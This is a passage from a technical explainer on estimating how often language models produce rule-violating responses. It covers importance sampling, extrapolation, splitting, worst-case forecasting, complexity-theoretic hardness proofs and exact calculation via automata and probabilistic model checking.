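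The estimates varied greatly with the wording of the request. For Phi-4, the estimated probability of a harmful response was 5 × 10⁻¹² for one request and 0.15% for the most harmful of 25 paraphrases.

### Extrapolating from less rare events

An evaluator can also measure the violation rate where violations are common and extrapolate to cases where they are rare. In the 2026 post *Predicting Rare LLM Failures with 30× Fewer Rollouts*, Pernice and Aranguri blended the token scores of Qwen 3 4B and a less safe variant in different proportions, then measured how often each blend complied with a harmful request. The logarithm of the compliance rate fell roughly in a straight line as the original model's share rose. They fitted a line to the blends that complied less than half the time and extended it to estimate the original model's compliance rate.

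Suppose blends containing 50%, 60% and 70% of the original model comply in 40%, 10% and 2.5% of draws. The rate falls fourfold at each step, so a straight line fitted to the logarithms of the rates predicts 0.04% for the original. But with 100 draws per blend, the last count could easily be one or five instead of two or three, which would change the prediction to 0.005% or 0.2%.

The thirtyfold saving in the title refers to ranking requests. Pernice and Aranguri took harmful requests with which the model had not complied in 100 draws, and tested how reliably each method scored those it complied with at least once in 100,000 draws above those it never did. Extrapolation matched ordinary sampling while using up to 30 times fewer draws, but a method can rank requests well and still be wrong about every probability by a factor of ten. Extrapolation also beat importance sampling in this test,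 though their importance sampling drew directly from the less safe variant, without the blending and tuning that Angell and colleagues used. Pernice and Aranguri acknowledge that the straight line is an empirical pattern that may not hold elsewhere.

Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, used a series of increasingly biased distributions without assuming a trend between them. They estimated how often TinyStories-8M, a small model that writes children's stories, continues one opening with text that has an unusually high reading age. Their program repeatedly cuts a story at a random point and has the model write a new ending. It always keeps an ending that raises the reading age and sometimes keeps one that lowers it. The program strengthens this preference in stages, and a reweighting calculation combines all the stages into one estimate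 for the original model.

Dorman and colleagues generated about 400 million tokens this way and a similar number by ordinary sampling. The biased samples reached probabilities orders of magnitude lower. When they doubled the length of the runs, some estimates for the rarest stories changed by nearly their own size, so they regard those estimates as probably right to within an order of magnitude. Strongly biased runs also tended to get stuck on repetitive text, such as "ru" repeated dozens of times. The method needs a score that can rise gradually, so a pass-or-fail checker has to be replaced with a graded substitute, such as a count of suspicious words.

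Splitting is a related technique that treats a rare event as a series of more common ones. If one response in ten reaches a first danger level, one in ten of those reaches a second, and so on for six levels, the last level has a probability of one in a million. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) uses splitting to estimate how often random prompts cause extremely long or repetitive responses, in some cases with only 200 evaluations.

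*Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) applies a similar idea to a fixed input and draws only from the original model. Suppose a program has 1,000 half-written responses, each with a weight of 0.001, and 10 of them look dangerous. It can make 500 copies from the dangerous-looking group, each weighted 0.01/500, and keep 500 from the harmless-looking group, each weighted 0.99/500. The model then continues all of them. Each group's total weight is unchanged, so misjudging which responses look dangerous makes the estimate less precise but does not bias it.

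Each request has its own probability of producing a violation. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, use the requests an evaluator has tested to forecast the highest such probability among a much larger number of requests. They found that the logarithm of the highest probability tends to shrink toward zero by a constant factor each time the number of requests grows tenfold. For example, if the highest probability is 10⁻⁶ among 100 requests and 10⁻⁴ among 1,000, the exponent has shrunk by a third. The forecast is then about 10⁻²·⁷, or 0.2%, for 10,000 requests and 1.7% for 100,000. In practice, they fit the trend to the ten highest probabilities in the test set.

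They tested the method on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Haiku and their base versions, using requests for instructions to make 19 dangerous substances. They used 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the worst case among 10,000 to 90,000. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, and too low 34% of the time. The average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, a factor of about 50.

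Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes little compute but leaves out every other way of giving the same information. In a smaller test that sampled full responses from Claude 3.5 Haiku, the average error was only 0.17 orders of magnitude. Jones and colleagues never forecast more than three orders of magnitude beyond the test set, and they assumed that future requests would come from the same distribution as the tested ones.

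### A violation that the altered model almost never produces

All these methods give estimates, and an estimate can be far too low with no sign of it in the data. Suppose the retrained toy model has a second fault, so that it uses `rm` once in a million responses and mentions `/etc/passwd` once in 100,000. The altered model still uses `rm` in half its responses but mentions `/etc/passwd` only once in ten million. If no response does both, the true violation rate is 11 in a million.

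An evaluator who takes 10,000 draws from the altered model has a 0.1% chance of seeing `/etc/passwd`. In the other 99.9% of tests, about 5,000 responses contain `rm`, each with a weight of 0.000002. The evaluator then reports a rate of one in a million with a 95% margin of error of 2%, although the true rate is 11 times larger.

The estimate is still unbiased, but that doesn't help someone who runs the test once. When `/etc/passwd` does appear, its weight is 0.00001/0.0000001 = 100, so a single occurrence raises the estimate to 1%, about 900 times the true rate. One such result in a thousand tests brings the average up to the true rate of exactly 11 in a million.

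Ordinary sampling is less precise here but also less misleading. In about 90% of tests with 10,000 ordinary draws, the evaluator would find no violations and report a rate below 0.03%, which is a loose but correct upper limit.

In *Deep Probabilistic Accelerated Evaluation* (2020), Arief, Huang and colleagues proved that the same thing can happen in a simple setting. Suppose a number drawn from a standard bell curve counts as a failure if it is above 4 or below −3. An evaluator who knows only about the upper region draws from a bell curve centred on 4, and those draws land in the lower region about once in 800 billion times. The estimate settles at 0.003%, while the true probability is 0.14%, and the measured error looks reasonable. A follow-up paper, *Certifiable Deep Importance Sampling for Rare-Event Simulation of Black-Box Systems* (2021), calls this "the dangerous pitfall of undiagnosed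 under-estimation".

Arief and colleagues warn that the cross-entropy method carries this risk. It tunes the sampling distribution to the failures found so far, so it can overlook other kinds of failure. Angell and colleagues use a version of the method to choose their settings. Their estimates may still be good, because a model that refuses less often probably gives most kinds of harmful response more often. But some kinds could become rarer, such as a response that begins with a refusal and then gives the harmful information anyway.

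Extrapolation has the same weakness. In the toy example, `rm` would become steadily rarer across blends of the two models, and the fitted line would give an estimate of about one in a million. The method of Liu and colleagues is less vulnerable because it always keeps some harmless-looking responses and draws from the original model. But with 10,000 responses, it would probably miss a fault that occurs once in 100,000 and looks harmless until the last token.

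### What agreement with brute-force sampling shows

Angell and colleagues checked their estimates against 10,000 ordinary draws per request. Agreement is good evidence that they calculated the weights correctly and that the altered model covers the kinds of violation that ordinary sampling finds. It provides little evidence about rarer violations, because the comparison excludes requests for which the ordinary draws contained no harmful response. According to the table above, this excludes about 73% of the requests for Phi-4 and 82% for Olmo-3-7B.

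The check can be imprecise even for the remaining requests. Ten harmful responses in 10,000 give a Clopper–Pearson interval from 0.05% to 0.18%, so an estimate that is off by half could still appear to agree. A request with a true rate of one in 100,000 enters the comparison only if a harmful response appears in the sample, and the brute-force estimate is then at least ten times too high.

The estimate of 5 × 10⁻¹² for Phi-4 is far too small for such a check to confirm. After 10,000 draws without a violation, the upper limit is 0.03%, about 60 million times higher. Confirming by ordinary sampling that the rate is below 5 × 10⁻¹² would take about 600 billion draws without a violation. For the same request, the estimate for Qwen2.5-7B was zero, which cannot be the true probability of a harmful response because the model gives every token a nonzero probability.

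In the toy example, a brute-force check with 10,000 draws would usually find no violations, which is consistent with both the estimate and the true rate. A million draws would reveal the error, since about 11 violations would appear where the estimate predicts one, but this would take 100 times as many draws as the test.

Wu and Hilton had a stronger check because their models were small and output only single tokens. They established the true probabilities using 4.3 billion random inputs, enough for a one-in-a-billion event to appear about four times.

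### Recovering a sound statement

Importance sampling can give a lower limit on the violation rate with a stated confidence. A non-negative estimate whose average is the true rate p has at most a 5% chance of being 20p or more. Dividing the estimate by 20 therefore gives a valid 95% lower limit, however much the weights vary. In the toy example, the evaluator can state with 95% confidence that the rate is at least one in 20 million.

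A sound upper limit requires a cap on the weights. One way to cap them is to choose the model for each response by a fair coin toss and use the combined distribution in the weight formula. Every response then has at least half its original probability, so no weight can exceed 2. In the toy example, 10,000 such draws would usually contain `rm` but not `/etc/passwd`, and a method for averages of bounded values would give an upper limit of about 0.06%. This limit is sound, but it is twice what 10,000 ordinary draws with no violations would give. Blending the two models token by token, as Angell and colleagues do, gives a much weaker cap. With equal shares, the weight of a 32-token response can be as high as 2³², or about 4.3 billion.

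To get a tighter upper bound than ordinary sampling gives, the evaluator has to prove that the altered model makes every violation more likely. If each violation were at least 100 times as likely as under the target, none could have a weight above 0.01, and 10,000 draws could support an upper bound of a few in a million. For a constraint judged by a classifier, such a proof would have to cover violations that nobody has found. Arief and colleagues avoid this problem in simulations of physical systems by assuming that if a situation causes a failure, every more extreme situation does too. They can then learn a region that contains all the failures and use its probability as an upper bound, but text has no comparable order from mild to extreme.

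The altered model can also be used only to find violations. The evaluator ignores the weights and adds up the target's exact probability for each distinct violating response. The total is a deterministic lower bound on p. If the draws contain 40 different `rm` commands with a combined probability of 0.9 in a million under the target, the violation rate is at least that high.

This works best when responses are short or when the constraint is prefix-closed, so that one violating prefix accounts for all its continuations. It helps little with long free-form text. A response of 100 tokens, each with a probability of one half, has a probability of about 8 × 10⁻³¹, so even a million such violations add almost nothing to the lower bound. An upper bound on p requires the same calculation for responses that pass, which a search through the tree of possible outputs can provide.

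## Why the exact probability cannot be computed in general

One way to calculate P exactly is to add up the probabilities of all the responses that pass, but a model with a vocabulary of V tokens and a length limit of L tokens can give about V^L responses. For the toy model, with a vocabulary of 16 tokens and a limit of five, that is about a million, which a laptop can handle. A model with a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens and a limit of 32 can give about 10¹⁶⁰ responses, and a computer checking 10¹⁸ a second would need more than 10¹³⁴ years to check them all.

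### Long sums with short answers

A long sum can be easy to evaluate. For example, the first forward pass gives the total probability of all the toy responses that begin with `rm`, which is 0.12. *Formal Aspects of Language Modeling* (2023) calls this total a prefix probability. If a model instead drew each token independently, with a 1% chance of `rm` at every position, the probability that 32 tokens never include `rm` would be 0.99³², or about 0.72. This one power would replace a sum over 10¹⁶⁰ sequences.

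The second shortcut works because the probabilities of later tokens do not depend on earlier ones, so one calculation serves every branch. Models with a small fixed memory allow something similar. A language model's next-token probabilities, however, depend on the whole text so far. *On the Efficient Marginalization of Probabilistic Sequence Models* (2024) points out that each internal state of such a model therefore has its own tree of V^K possible continuations of K tokens, and results cannot be reused between branches in the usual way. *Semantic Probabilistic Control of Language Models* (Ahmed, Belem and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of the probability that a text ends in the word "love". A model with independent tokens gives this probability directly, but for a language model it is a sum over every possible text before the last word.

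This does not rule out a faster method than listing all responses, but complexity theory provides evidence against an efficient one. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the size of the problem, such as its square or cube. Listing all responses is not efficient, because each extra token multiplies the work by V. If an efficient method for computing P would also solve a problem for which decades of work have produced no efficient method, then an efficient method for P probably does not exist.

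### Turning a formula into a language model

The problem used for the comparison is counting the solutions of a logical formula. Take

(a or b) and (b or not c),

where each letter is either true or false. Of the eight possible assignments, five make the formula true. Each extra letter doubles the number of assignments, and 100 letters have about 1.3 × 10³⁰. No known method avoids this kind of growth for every formula. Complexity theorists use the name #P for the class of counting problems in which each candidate is quick to check. A problem is #P-hard if an efficient method for it would give an efficient method for everything in #P.

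Pachet and Roy (2026), in *Hidden Biases in Conditioning Autoregressive Models*, prove that exact probabilities are #P-hard by building a model out of the formula. The model has five tokens: 0, 1, two fillers and the end marker. For a formula with m letters, it works as follows:

1. The model writes m digits, each 0 or 1 with probability 1/2. Together they spell out a random assignment, with 1 for true.
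2. It then tests the assignment. If the formula is true, the model ends the response with certainty.
3. If the formula is false, the model writes one of the two fillers, each with probability 1/2, and ends the response after that.

The checker passes a response if the end marker is token number m + 1. In the example, a passing response is three digits followed by the end marker.

| Digits (a, b, c) | Formula | What the model does next | Contribution to P |
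|---|---|---|---|
| 000 | false | writes a filler | 0 |
| 001 | false | writes a filler | 0 |
| 010 | true | ends | 1/8 |
| 011 | true | ends | 1/8 |
| 100 | true | ends | 1/8 |
| 101 | false | writes a filler | 0 |
| 110 | true | ends | 1/8 |
| 111 | true | ends | 1/8 |

P is 5/8, or 0.625, and multiplying it by 8 gives back the number of solutions. In general,

P = (number of solutions) / 2ᵐ.

The model is quick to build, and each forward pass is quick because testing one assignment only requires checking each part of the formula once. An efficient algorithm for computing P for every such model would therefore give an efficient way to count the solutions of every formula.

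The constraint in this proof is very simple, since it concerns only the length of the response. Pachet and Roy draw the same conclusion for a line of verse with a required number of syllables, because when every token in a model has one syllable, the number of syllables equals the length.

A second proof uses the two fillers. They split the probability of each failed assignment in half, so the five passing responses each have probability 1/8 and the six others 1/16. Finding the most probable response would then give a solution whenever one exists. Deciding whether a formula has a solution is the standard example of an NP problem, a yes-or-no question for which a proposed solution is quick to check. Finding the most probable response is therefore NP-hard, meaning an efficient method for it would solve every NP problem efficiently.

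Pachet and Roy's model uses probabilities of exactly 0 and 1, which a real language model never gives at temperature 1. The argument still works if the model ends after the digits with probability 0.99 when they make the formula true and 0.01 when they make it false. Then P = (5 × 0.99 + 3 × 0.01)/8 = 0.6225, and multiplying by 8 gives 4.98, which still rounds to 5. Formulas with more variables need a value smaller than 0.01, and for m variables anything below 1/2ᵐ⁺² is small enough.

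*Where is the signal in tokenization space?* (2024) uses a margin of this kind to prove #P-hardness when every token probability is strictly between 0 and 1. The proof concerns the total probability of a text, summed over all the ways of splitting it into tokens. This sum matters for guarantees because a real model may be able to write `rm` either as one token or as `r` followed by `m`, and a bound on how often the text appears has to include both.

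### A simple model with a difficult checker

The formula can also go into the checker. If the model only tosses coins and the checker tests whether the results satisfy the formula, P is again the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ.

The checker can be a list of banned patterns instead of a formula. *Sampling Markov Models under Constraints* (Rivaud and Pachet, 2018) uses the fact that each part of a formula rules out one pattern of digits. In the example, "a or b" is false for any string that begins with 00, and "b or not c" is false for any string that ends with 01. The list is then 00\* and \*01, where the star stands for either digit. Each pattern bans two strings, but 001 matches both, so the list bans three strings rather than four.

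With many patterns, there are too many overlaps to track. Counting the banned strings is #P-hard even if every pattern fixes only two positions. Finding one string that avoids all such patterns is easy, so a counting problem can be hard even when the corresponding yes-or-no question is easy.

Checkers that judge meaning add another difficulty. Ahmed and colleagues describe constraints such as "not toxic" as doubly hard. A program can often compile a rule about words into a compact diagram of every text that obeys it, then use the diagram for calculations. It has no such diagram for a neural classifier, and compiling even a single artificial neuron is NP-hard. An evaluator with a neural checker may therefore have no efficient way to compute P, even if the model is very simple.

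### The same difficulty in Bayesian networks

These proofs repeat a pattern from 1990s work on Bayesian networks. A Bayesian network is a set of random variables, each with a table that gives its probabilities for given values of certain other variables. A language model is an extreme case, in which every token depends on all the earlier ones and a neural network replaces the tables.

In *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Inference Using Bayesian Belief Networks* (1990), Cooper proved that computing a probability in a Bayesian belief network is NP-hard. His construction resembles Pachet and Roy's. Some nodes are coin tosses that stand for the variables of a logical formula, others record whether each part of the formula holds, and the last node is true if every part holds. In *On the Hardness of Approximate Reasoning* (1996), Roth showed that computing the exact probability is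 #P-hard, and that even approximating it to within a very large factor is NP-hard.

In *Approximating Probabilistic Inference in Bayesian Belief Networks Is NP-Hard* (1993), Dagum and Luby proved that no efficient method can guarantee an estimate of a conditional probability with an additive error below one half, unless every NP problem can be solved efficiently. An evaluator needs a conditional probability to determine, for example, what fraction of the responses that mention a password also reveal it.

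For example, suppose a model writes one extra digit and then the m digits of an assignment, choosing each digit uniformly at random from 0 and 1. A response meets the condition if the extra digit is 1 and the rest solve the formula, or if the extra digit is 0 and the rest are all 1s. If the formula has C solutions, the share of these responses that begin with 1 is C/(C + 1). This share is zero if the formula has no solution and at least one half if it has any, so an estimate within 0.2 of the truth would determine whether a solution exists. Ordinary sampling fails because almost no draws meet the condition. If the condition is common, the evaluator can discard the draws that do not meet it.

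### Exact, relative and additive error

How hard the problem is depends on what the evaluator wants to know.

| Question | Difficulty in the worst case |
|---|---|
| What is P exactly? | #P-hard |
| Is P at least a threshold τ? | essentially as hard as computing P |
| Can a violation occur at all? | NP-hard |
| What is the violation rate p, to within 10% of its value? | no efficient method, even a randomised one, unless NP problems have one |
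| What is P, to within 0.01? | easy with random sampling |

Any method that answers the threshold question can also find the exact probability, by repeating the question with different thresholds. In Pachet and Roy's model, P is always a multiple of 1/2ᵐ. Asking whether P is at least 1/2, then 1/4 or 3/4, and so on, halves the possible range each time and finds P after about m + 1 questions. The three-letter formula needs at most four questions.

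Reversing the checker, so that ending after m digits counts as the violation, shows the difficulty for rare violations. The violation probability p is then the number of solutions divided by 2ᵐ, which is above zero only if the formula has a solution. Deciding whether any violation is possible is therefore NP-hard. An unmodified model at temperature 1 can always produce a violation, so the question matters mainly when a setting such as top-k or top-p rules out some tokens.

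An estimate with a relative error of 10% must be exactly zero when p is zero, so computing one is also NP-hard. The problem remains even if p is never exactly zero. Suppose the formula has 30 letters and the model ends after a wrong assignment with probability 1/4³⁰. The violation rate is then about 10⁻¹⁸ if the formula has no solution and at least about 10⁻⁹ if it has one, so even an estimate wrong by a factor of 1,000 in either direction would be enough to tell the two cases apart. Therefore, no version of importance sampling or splitting can be both efficient and reliable for every model unless NP problems have efficient randomised methods, which few complexity theorists expect.

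Some #P-hard counts can still be estimated with a small relative error. In 1983, Karp and Luby found a way to do this for the number of strings banned by a list of patterns. Their method picks a pattern with probability proportional to the number of strings it bans, then picks one of those strings at random. The draw counts only if no earlier pattern on the list also bans the string. For 00\* and \*01, which ban two strings each, three quarters of the draws count on average, and three quarters of 2 + 2 is 3, the correct number.

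The method has to draw a random string that matches a given pattern, which is easy if the model tosses coins. For a language model, the evaluator would have to draw from all responses that have certain text at a later position. Pachet and Roy prove that generating such responses token by token, in exactly the right proportions, requires #P-hard calculations.

Estimating P to within a fixed additive error is a much weaker requirement than computing it exactly. For any model, the 18,445 draws given by the Okamoto bound are enough to estimate P to within 0.01 with 95% confidence. This is consistent with the hardness of exact counting, because in a formula with 100 Boolean variables, an error of 0.01 in P is an error of about 10²⁸ in the number of solutions.

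All the hardness results assume that formulas have no efficient method, which nobody has proved. Whether NP problems have efficient methods is the P versus NP problem, where "P" means the class of efficiently solvable yes-or-no problems, not the satisfaction probability. *AI and P vs NP problem* (The News International, 2026) still listed it as unsolved on 28 November 2026. If NP problems surprisingly turned out to be easy, relative-error estimates would be easy too, by a theorem that Stockmeyer proved in the 1980s, but exact counting might still be hard.

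Anthropic and OpenAI proved an algebraic counterpart in the same month, as Aaronson (2026) describes in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*. Their result concerns the permanent, a number calculated from a square table of numbers. When every entry is 0 or 1, the permanent counts the ways to pair each row with a different column so that every chosen entry is 1, and computing this count is #P-hard. The proofs show that no method that uses only additions and multiplications can compute the permanent in a polynomial number of steps. An ordinary computer can also inspect digits and choose its next step accordingly, so the result does not settle the question for computers in general.

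### What a deterministic method has to examine

Random sampling can estimate P to within 0.01 with little compute. A deterministic method that can only run the model and read its next-token probabilities cannot do this for every model, and the proof relies on no unproven assumptions.

Each model in a family writes 30 random binary digits and then either ends its response or writes a filler. The checker passes the responses that end right after the digits. The models differ only in which of the 2³⁰ (about 1.07 billion) digit strings they end after. A deterministic method queries one prefix per forward pass, may use earlier answers to choose the next prefix, and then reports a number.

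Suppose that whenever the method asks about a complete string of 30 digits, the answer is that the model ends there. After k such queries, at least two models fit everything the method has seen. One ends after every string, so its P is 1. The other ends only after the k strings that the method asked about, so its P is k/2³⁰. The method has received identical answers from both and must report the same number for both. For at least one of them, that number is wrong by half the distance or more:

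error ≥ ½ × (1 − k/2³⁰).

To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the method must query at least 98% of the strings, which takes about 1.05 billion forward passes. Querying shorter prefixes provides no information, because every model in the family continues them with a fair coin toss. The 18,445 random draws take at most about 590,000 passes. The argument does not apply to them because nobody can build a misleading model around queries they cannot predict.

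An adversary argument applies to any model and checker that the method can only query. If the unclassified responses have a total probability of u, they could all pass or all fail, so any single reported number could be wrong by u/2. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01, the method must classify all but 0.02 of the probability.

Heinrich and Novak's *Optimal Summation and Integration by Deterministic, Randomized, and Quantum Algorithms* surveys the same contrast for averages of N numbers between −1 and 1. The best deterministic method that reads n of the numbers has a worst-case error of (N − n)/N, even if it can use the numbers already read to choose the next one. The typical error of random sampling falls as 1/√n and hardly depends on N. If an evaluator reads 10,000 numbers out of a million, the worst-case deterministic error is 0.99 and the typical sampling error is about 0.01.

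The adversary argument limits the probability that a method may leave unresolved, but does not by itself determine how many responses the method must examine. P is easy to bound for a model that puts 99% of its probability on a few hundred responses, but much harder for the coin-tossing models, which spread their probability evenly over a vast number of responses. Suresh and colleagues prove that a search of the output tree must expand every unfinished prefix whose probability is above its tolerance. With a tolerance of 0.001, that takes 1,023 forward passes on a model that writes 30 random binary digits, after which the bounds on P are still 0 and 1.

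### Using the model's description

An evaluator who has the model's weights can do more than query it. The two models in the adversary argument have different weights, so a method that reads the weights could tell them apart without running either.

Most complexity theorists expect that efficient algorithms do not need randomness. Impagliazzo and Wigderson proved in 1997 that if some problem solvable in exponential time requires circuits of exponential size, then every efficient randomised algorithm for a yes-or-no problem has an efficient deterministic version. The deterministic version replaces the coin tosses with the output of a pseudorandom generator, which stretches a short seed into a long sequence that no small circuit can distinguish from real coin tosses. If the seed has 20 bits, a program can try all of the roughly one million seeds and average the results.

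In principle, the same construction would estimate P to within 0.01 without randomness. But the guarantee depends on the assumption about circuits, so it is weaker than a pair of bounds obtained by adding up probabilities. The method is also efficient only in the theoretical sense and could take far longer than ordinary sampling, so an evaluator gains little from it in practice.

### Responses with no length limit

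Without a length limit, some questions about P have no general method of solution, even with unlimited time. A model can write out the steps of a computer program and end its response only if the program stops. The probability that the response ends is then 1 if the program stops and 0 if it doesn't. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it stops, so no algorithm can estimate that probability even to within 0.4 for every model.

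Requiring that responses end with probability 1 makes estimates possible again. Suppose the model tosses a coin before each step of the program, ends the response on heads, and writes `rm` if the program stops. After 20 steps, only about one response in a million has not ended, so the evaluator knows the violation rate to within one in a million. Deciding whether that rate is exactly zero is still impossible in general, because the program might stop at step 10,000. Real systems always limit the length of responses, which removes this problem.

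### What the proofs say about a trained model

The hardness results show that no method is efficient for every model and input in a family, but they do not show whether any particular case is hard. For one trained model, one input and one length limit, P is a fixed number, and Pachet and Roy's proof does not rule out an easy way to find it. Their proof also uses a different model for each formula, and none of these models resembles one trained on text.

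A theorem in *Guaranteed Generation from Large Language Models* (Kim, Thonet and colleagues, 2024) removes part of this objection. The proof uses a single model that writes a problem followed by a proposed solution, and a single checker that tests whether the solution is right. It shows that if some NP problems cannot be solved efficiently, no efficient language model can generate only the responses that pass while preserving their relative probabilities. Such a model would be easy to build if the probability of passing could be computed efficiently after every prefix, by multiplying each token's probability by the probability of passing after it and rescaling. Computing the probability of passing can therefore be hard for some inputs even when the model is fixed. The theorem does not establish whether it is hard for typical inputs.

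The same limit applies in general to transformers, the networks behind most language models. A transformer can carry out Pachet and Roy's construction directly, with the small leak described above. Its attention mechanism copies the m digits to the last position, one artificial neuron for each part of the formula fires if that part is false, and the output layer ends the response if none of them fires. The number of neurons grows only in proportion to the length of the formula. An efficient method for computing P exactly for every transformer would therefore also give an efficient way to count the solutions of every formula.

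Trained models can be very different from the worst case. One example is the sum over ways of splitting a text into tokens, which is #P-hard to compute in general. *Where is the signal in tokenization space?* reports tests of this sum on Llama 2, Gemma and Mamba. For texts short enough to compute the total exactly, the standard split had practically all the probability. For longer texts, the total was estimated by importance sampling and was never meaningfully above the probability of the standard split. This is weaker evidence, because importance sampling can miss large contributions.

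Giving weight to the other splits, despite their small share of the probability, raised the models' accuracy on multiple-choice questions by an average of 0.7 to 2.2 percentage points, depending on the model. A small remainder can matter even more when violations are rare. If 99.9% of a model's probability is on responses known to pass, P is at least 0.999, but the probability of a violation could still be anywhere from 0 to 0.1%.

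## Models small enough for an exact answer

The hardness proofs use models whose next token can depend on everything written so far. If the next token depends only on a small record of the earlier text, an evaluator can calculate P exactly, even when the number of possible responses is enormous. The program that checks the constraint must also be able to read a response one token at a time and keep only a small record of what it has read.

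### Combining the model's memory with the checker's

Suppose a model writes only the letters a and b. The next letter is b 10% of the time after an a and 30% of the time after a b. Generation starts after an a, and the constraint is that "bb" never appears in the next ten letters.

The model's next letter depends only on the last one. The checker has to know the last letter and whether "bb" has already appeared. Let A be the probability that the text so far contains no "bb" and ends in a, and let B be the probability that it contains no "bb" and ends in b. Each new letter changes them as follows:

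new A = 0.9 × A + 0.7 × B,

new B = 0.1 × A.

The remaining 0.3 × B has just produced "bb". No later letter can undo that, so the calculation drops it.

| Letters written | A | B | Probability of no "bb" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.88 | 0.09 | 0.97 |
| 3 | 0.855 | 0.088 | 0.943 |
| 4 | 0.831 | 0.086 | 0.917 |
| 10 | 0.701 | 0.072 | 0.773 |

P is about 0.773, and finding it takes ten updates instead of a sum over 1,024 strings. The row for three letters is easy to check by hand. Of the eight possible strings, abb, bba and bbb violate the constraint, with probabilities of 0.027, 0.021 and 0.009, which leaves a probability of 0.943 that the constraint holds. For 100 letters there are about 10³⁰ strings, but 100 updates give the probability, 0.060.

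The method works because all texts without "bb" that end in a have the same probability of avoiding "bb" in the letters that follow, so the calculation can add their probabilities together and track only the total. In general, it tracks one total for each pair of a model state and a checker state. If the constraint were "at most three b's", the checker would have five states (zero, one, two, three or too many). With two possible last letters, there would be at most ten pairs.

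The exact calculation takes no extra computation when violations are rare. If b followed b only once in a million times, the same ten updates would give a violation probability of 8.3 × 10⁻⁷. Estimating this probability to within 10% by ordinary sampling would take about 465 million draws.

### Constraints that need too much memory

Computer scientists call a checker of this kind a deterministic finite automaton. It has a fixed set of states, and each token it reads moves it to exactly one next state. Some short constraints need a very large automaton. To detect two b's exactly twenty places apart, the checker has to record which of the last twenty letters were b, which takes about a million (2²⁰) states.

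A nondeterministic automaton can recognize the same texts with 22 states, because it can choose which b starts the pair and then count twenty places. But a single text can contain several such pairs, and these overlaps make counting hard, as they do for texts that match a list of banned patterns. Rivaud and Pachet point out that counting is easy when the automaton is deterministic.

Sun and Meel's *Provably Tractable NFA-Constrained Language Generation via HMMs* (2026) avoids this problem with a randomised approximation. The program works backward from the end of the response and stores a random sample of acceptable endings for each combined state. When an ending fits several guesses, the program assigns it to only one of them, much as Karp and Luby's method counts a string under only one pattern. The running time stays manageable, but the result is an estimate, with a small chance that its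 relative error exceeds the chosen limit.

### Probabilistic model checking

Engineers apply the same idea to many systems that do not produce text. *A Formally Verified IEEE 754 Floating-Point Implementation of Interval Iteration for MDPs* (Kohlen, Schäffeler and colleagues, 2025) mentions the probability that a file transfer eventually succeeds, and the probability that a queue in a chip's internal network overflows within a given number of clock cycles. In this technique, called probabilistic model checking, a user describes the system as a Markov chain, which is a set of states with fixed probabilities of moving between them, and marks some states as targets. A tool such as PRISM or Storm then calculates the probability of reaching a target.

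The ten-letter question had a fixed end, but users often ask whether something ever happens. Suppose the model in the example can also end its text, with probability 0.1 after either letter, and writes a correspondingly less often. Let x be the probability that "bb" eventually appears when the text so far has no "bb" and ends in a, and let y be the same probability when it ends in b. Looking one letter ahead gives two linear equations:

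x = 0.8x + 0.1y,

y = 0.6x + 0.3.

Their solution is x = 3/14, or about 0.214, which covers texts of every length.

A large system can have millions of equations, and tools usually solve them by value iteration. They set every unknown to zero, calculate the right-hand sides, use the results as the new values and repeat. After k rounds, each value is the probability of reaching a target within k steps, so the values approach the answer from below. Tools usually stop when a round changes every value by less than a chosen threshold, such as 10⁻⁶.

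This rule can stop far too early, because a small change may only mean that the system moves slowly. Suppose that at each step a program deletes a file with probability 10⁻⁷, ends safely with probability 10⁻⁷, and otherwise continues. The two endings are equally likely, so the probability of a deletion is one half. The first round of value iteration changes the estimate from 0 to 10⁻⁷. Because this change is below 10⁻⁶, the algorithm stops and returns an answer of practically zero.

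In *Sound Value Iteration*, Quatmann and Katoen (2018) ran PRISM and Storm on a small example whose correct answer is 0.75. With the precision set to 10⁻⁶, both returned 0.7248, an error about 25,000 times the precision. A precision of 10⁻⁸ improved the answer to 0.7497, but the output did not show how far off either answer was.

Interval iteration solves the problem by running a second calculation that starts from one instead of zero and approaches the answer from above. The answer always lies between the two values, and the tool stops when they are close enough. The tool first has to find the states that can never reach a target and set them to zero. Otherwise, the upper value for a state that only loops back to itself would stay at one, because its equation is x = x, which any number satisfies.

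The bounds are sound but can take a long time to converge. Quatmann and Katoen's example took about 300,000 rounds, and the file-deleting program would take about 66 million to reach an error of 10⁻⁶. Quatmann and Katoen's method is faster because it also uses the proportion of finished runs that reached the target. After one step of the file-deleting program, half of the finished runs have deleted a file. The unfinished runs are still in the starting state, so the same proportion applies to them and the method gives one half immediately. In a larger system, the proportion differs between states, and its lowest and highest values give the bounds.

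*Optimistic Value Iteration* (Hartmanns and Kaminski, 2019) guesses an upper bound and then proves it. A guess is correct if one more round does not raise any of its values. For the file-deleting program, a guess of 0.6 falls slightly after one round, so 0.6 is a valid upper bound. A guess of 0.4 rises, so this test does not confirm it.

Even a sound algorithm can give wrong answers if the program that runs it has errors. Kohlen and colleagues report that the published pseudocode for one sound method contains an omission that affects only one of 78 standard test models. Rounding can also cause errors, since computers store most decimal numbers inexactly. Kohlen and colleagues wrote a version of interval iteration that rounds every lower bound down and every upper bound up, and used a proof checker to prove that the program is correct. It runs about as fast as established tools.

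### Language models as Markov chains

A language model with a length limit is also a Markov chain if each possible prefix is a state. The chain has no loops, because every token makes the text longer. A single pass from the last token back to the first therefore gives the exact answer, with no risk of stopping too early. But no two prefixes share a state, so the number of states is as large as the number of possible texts.

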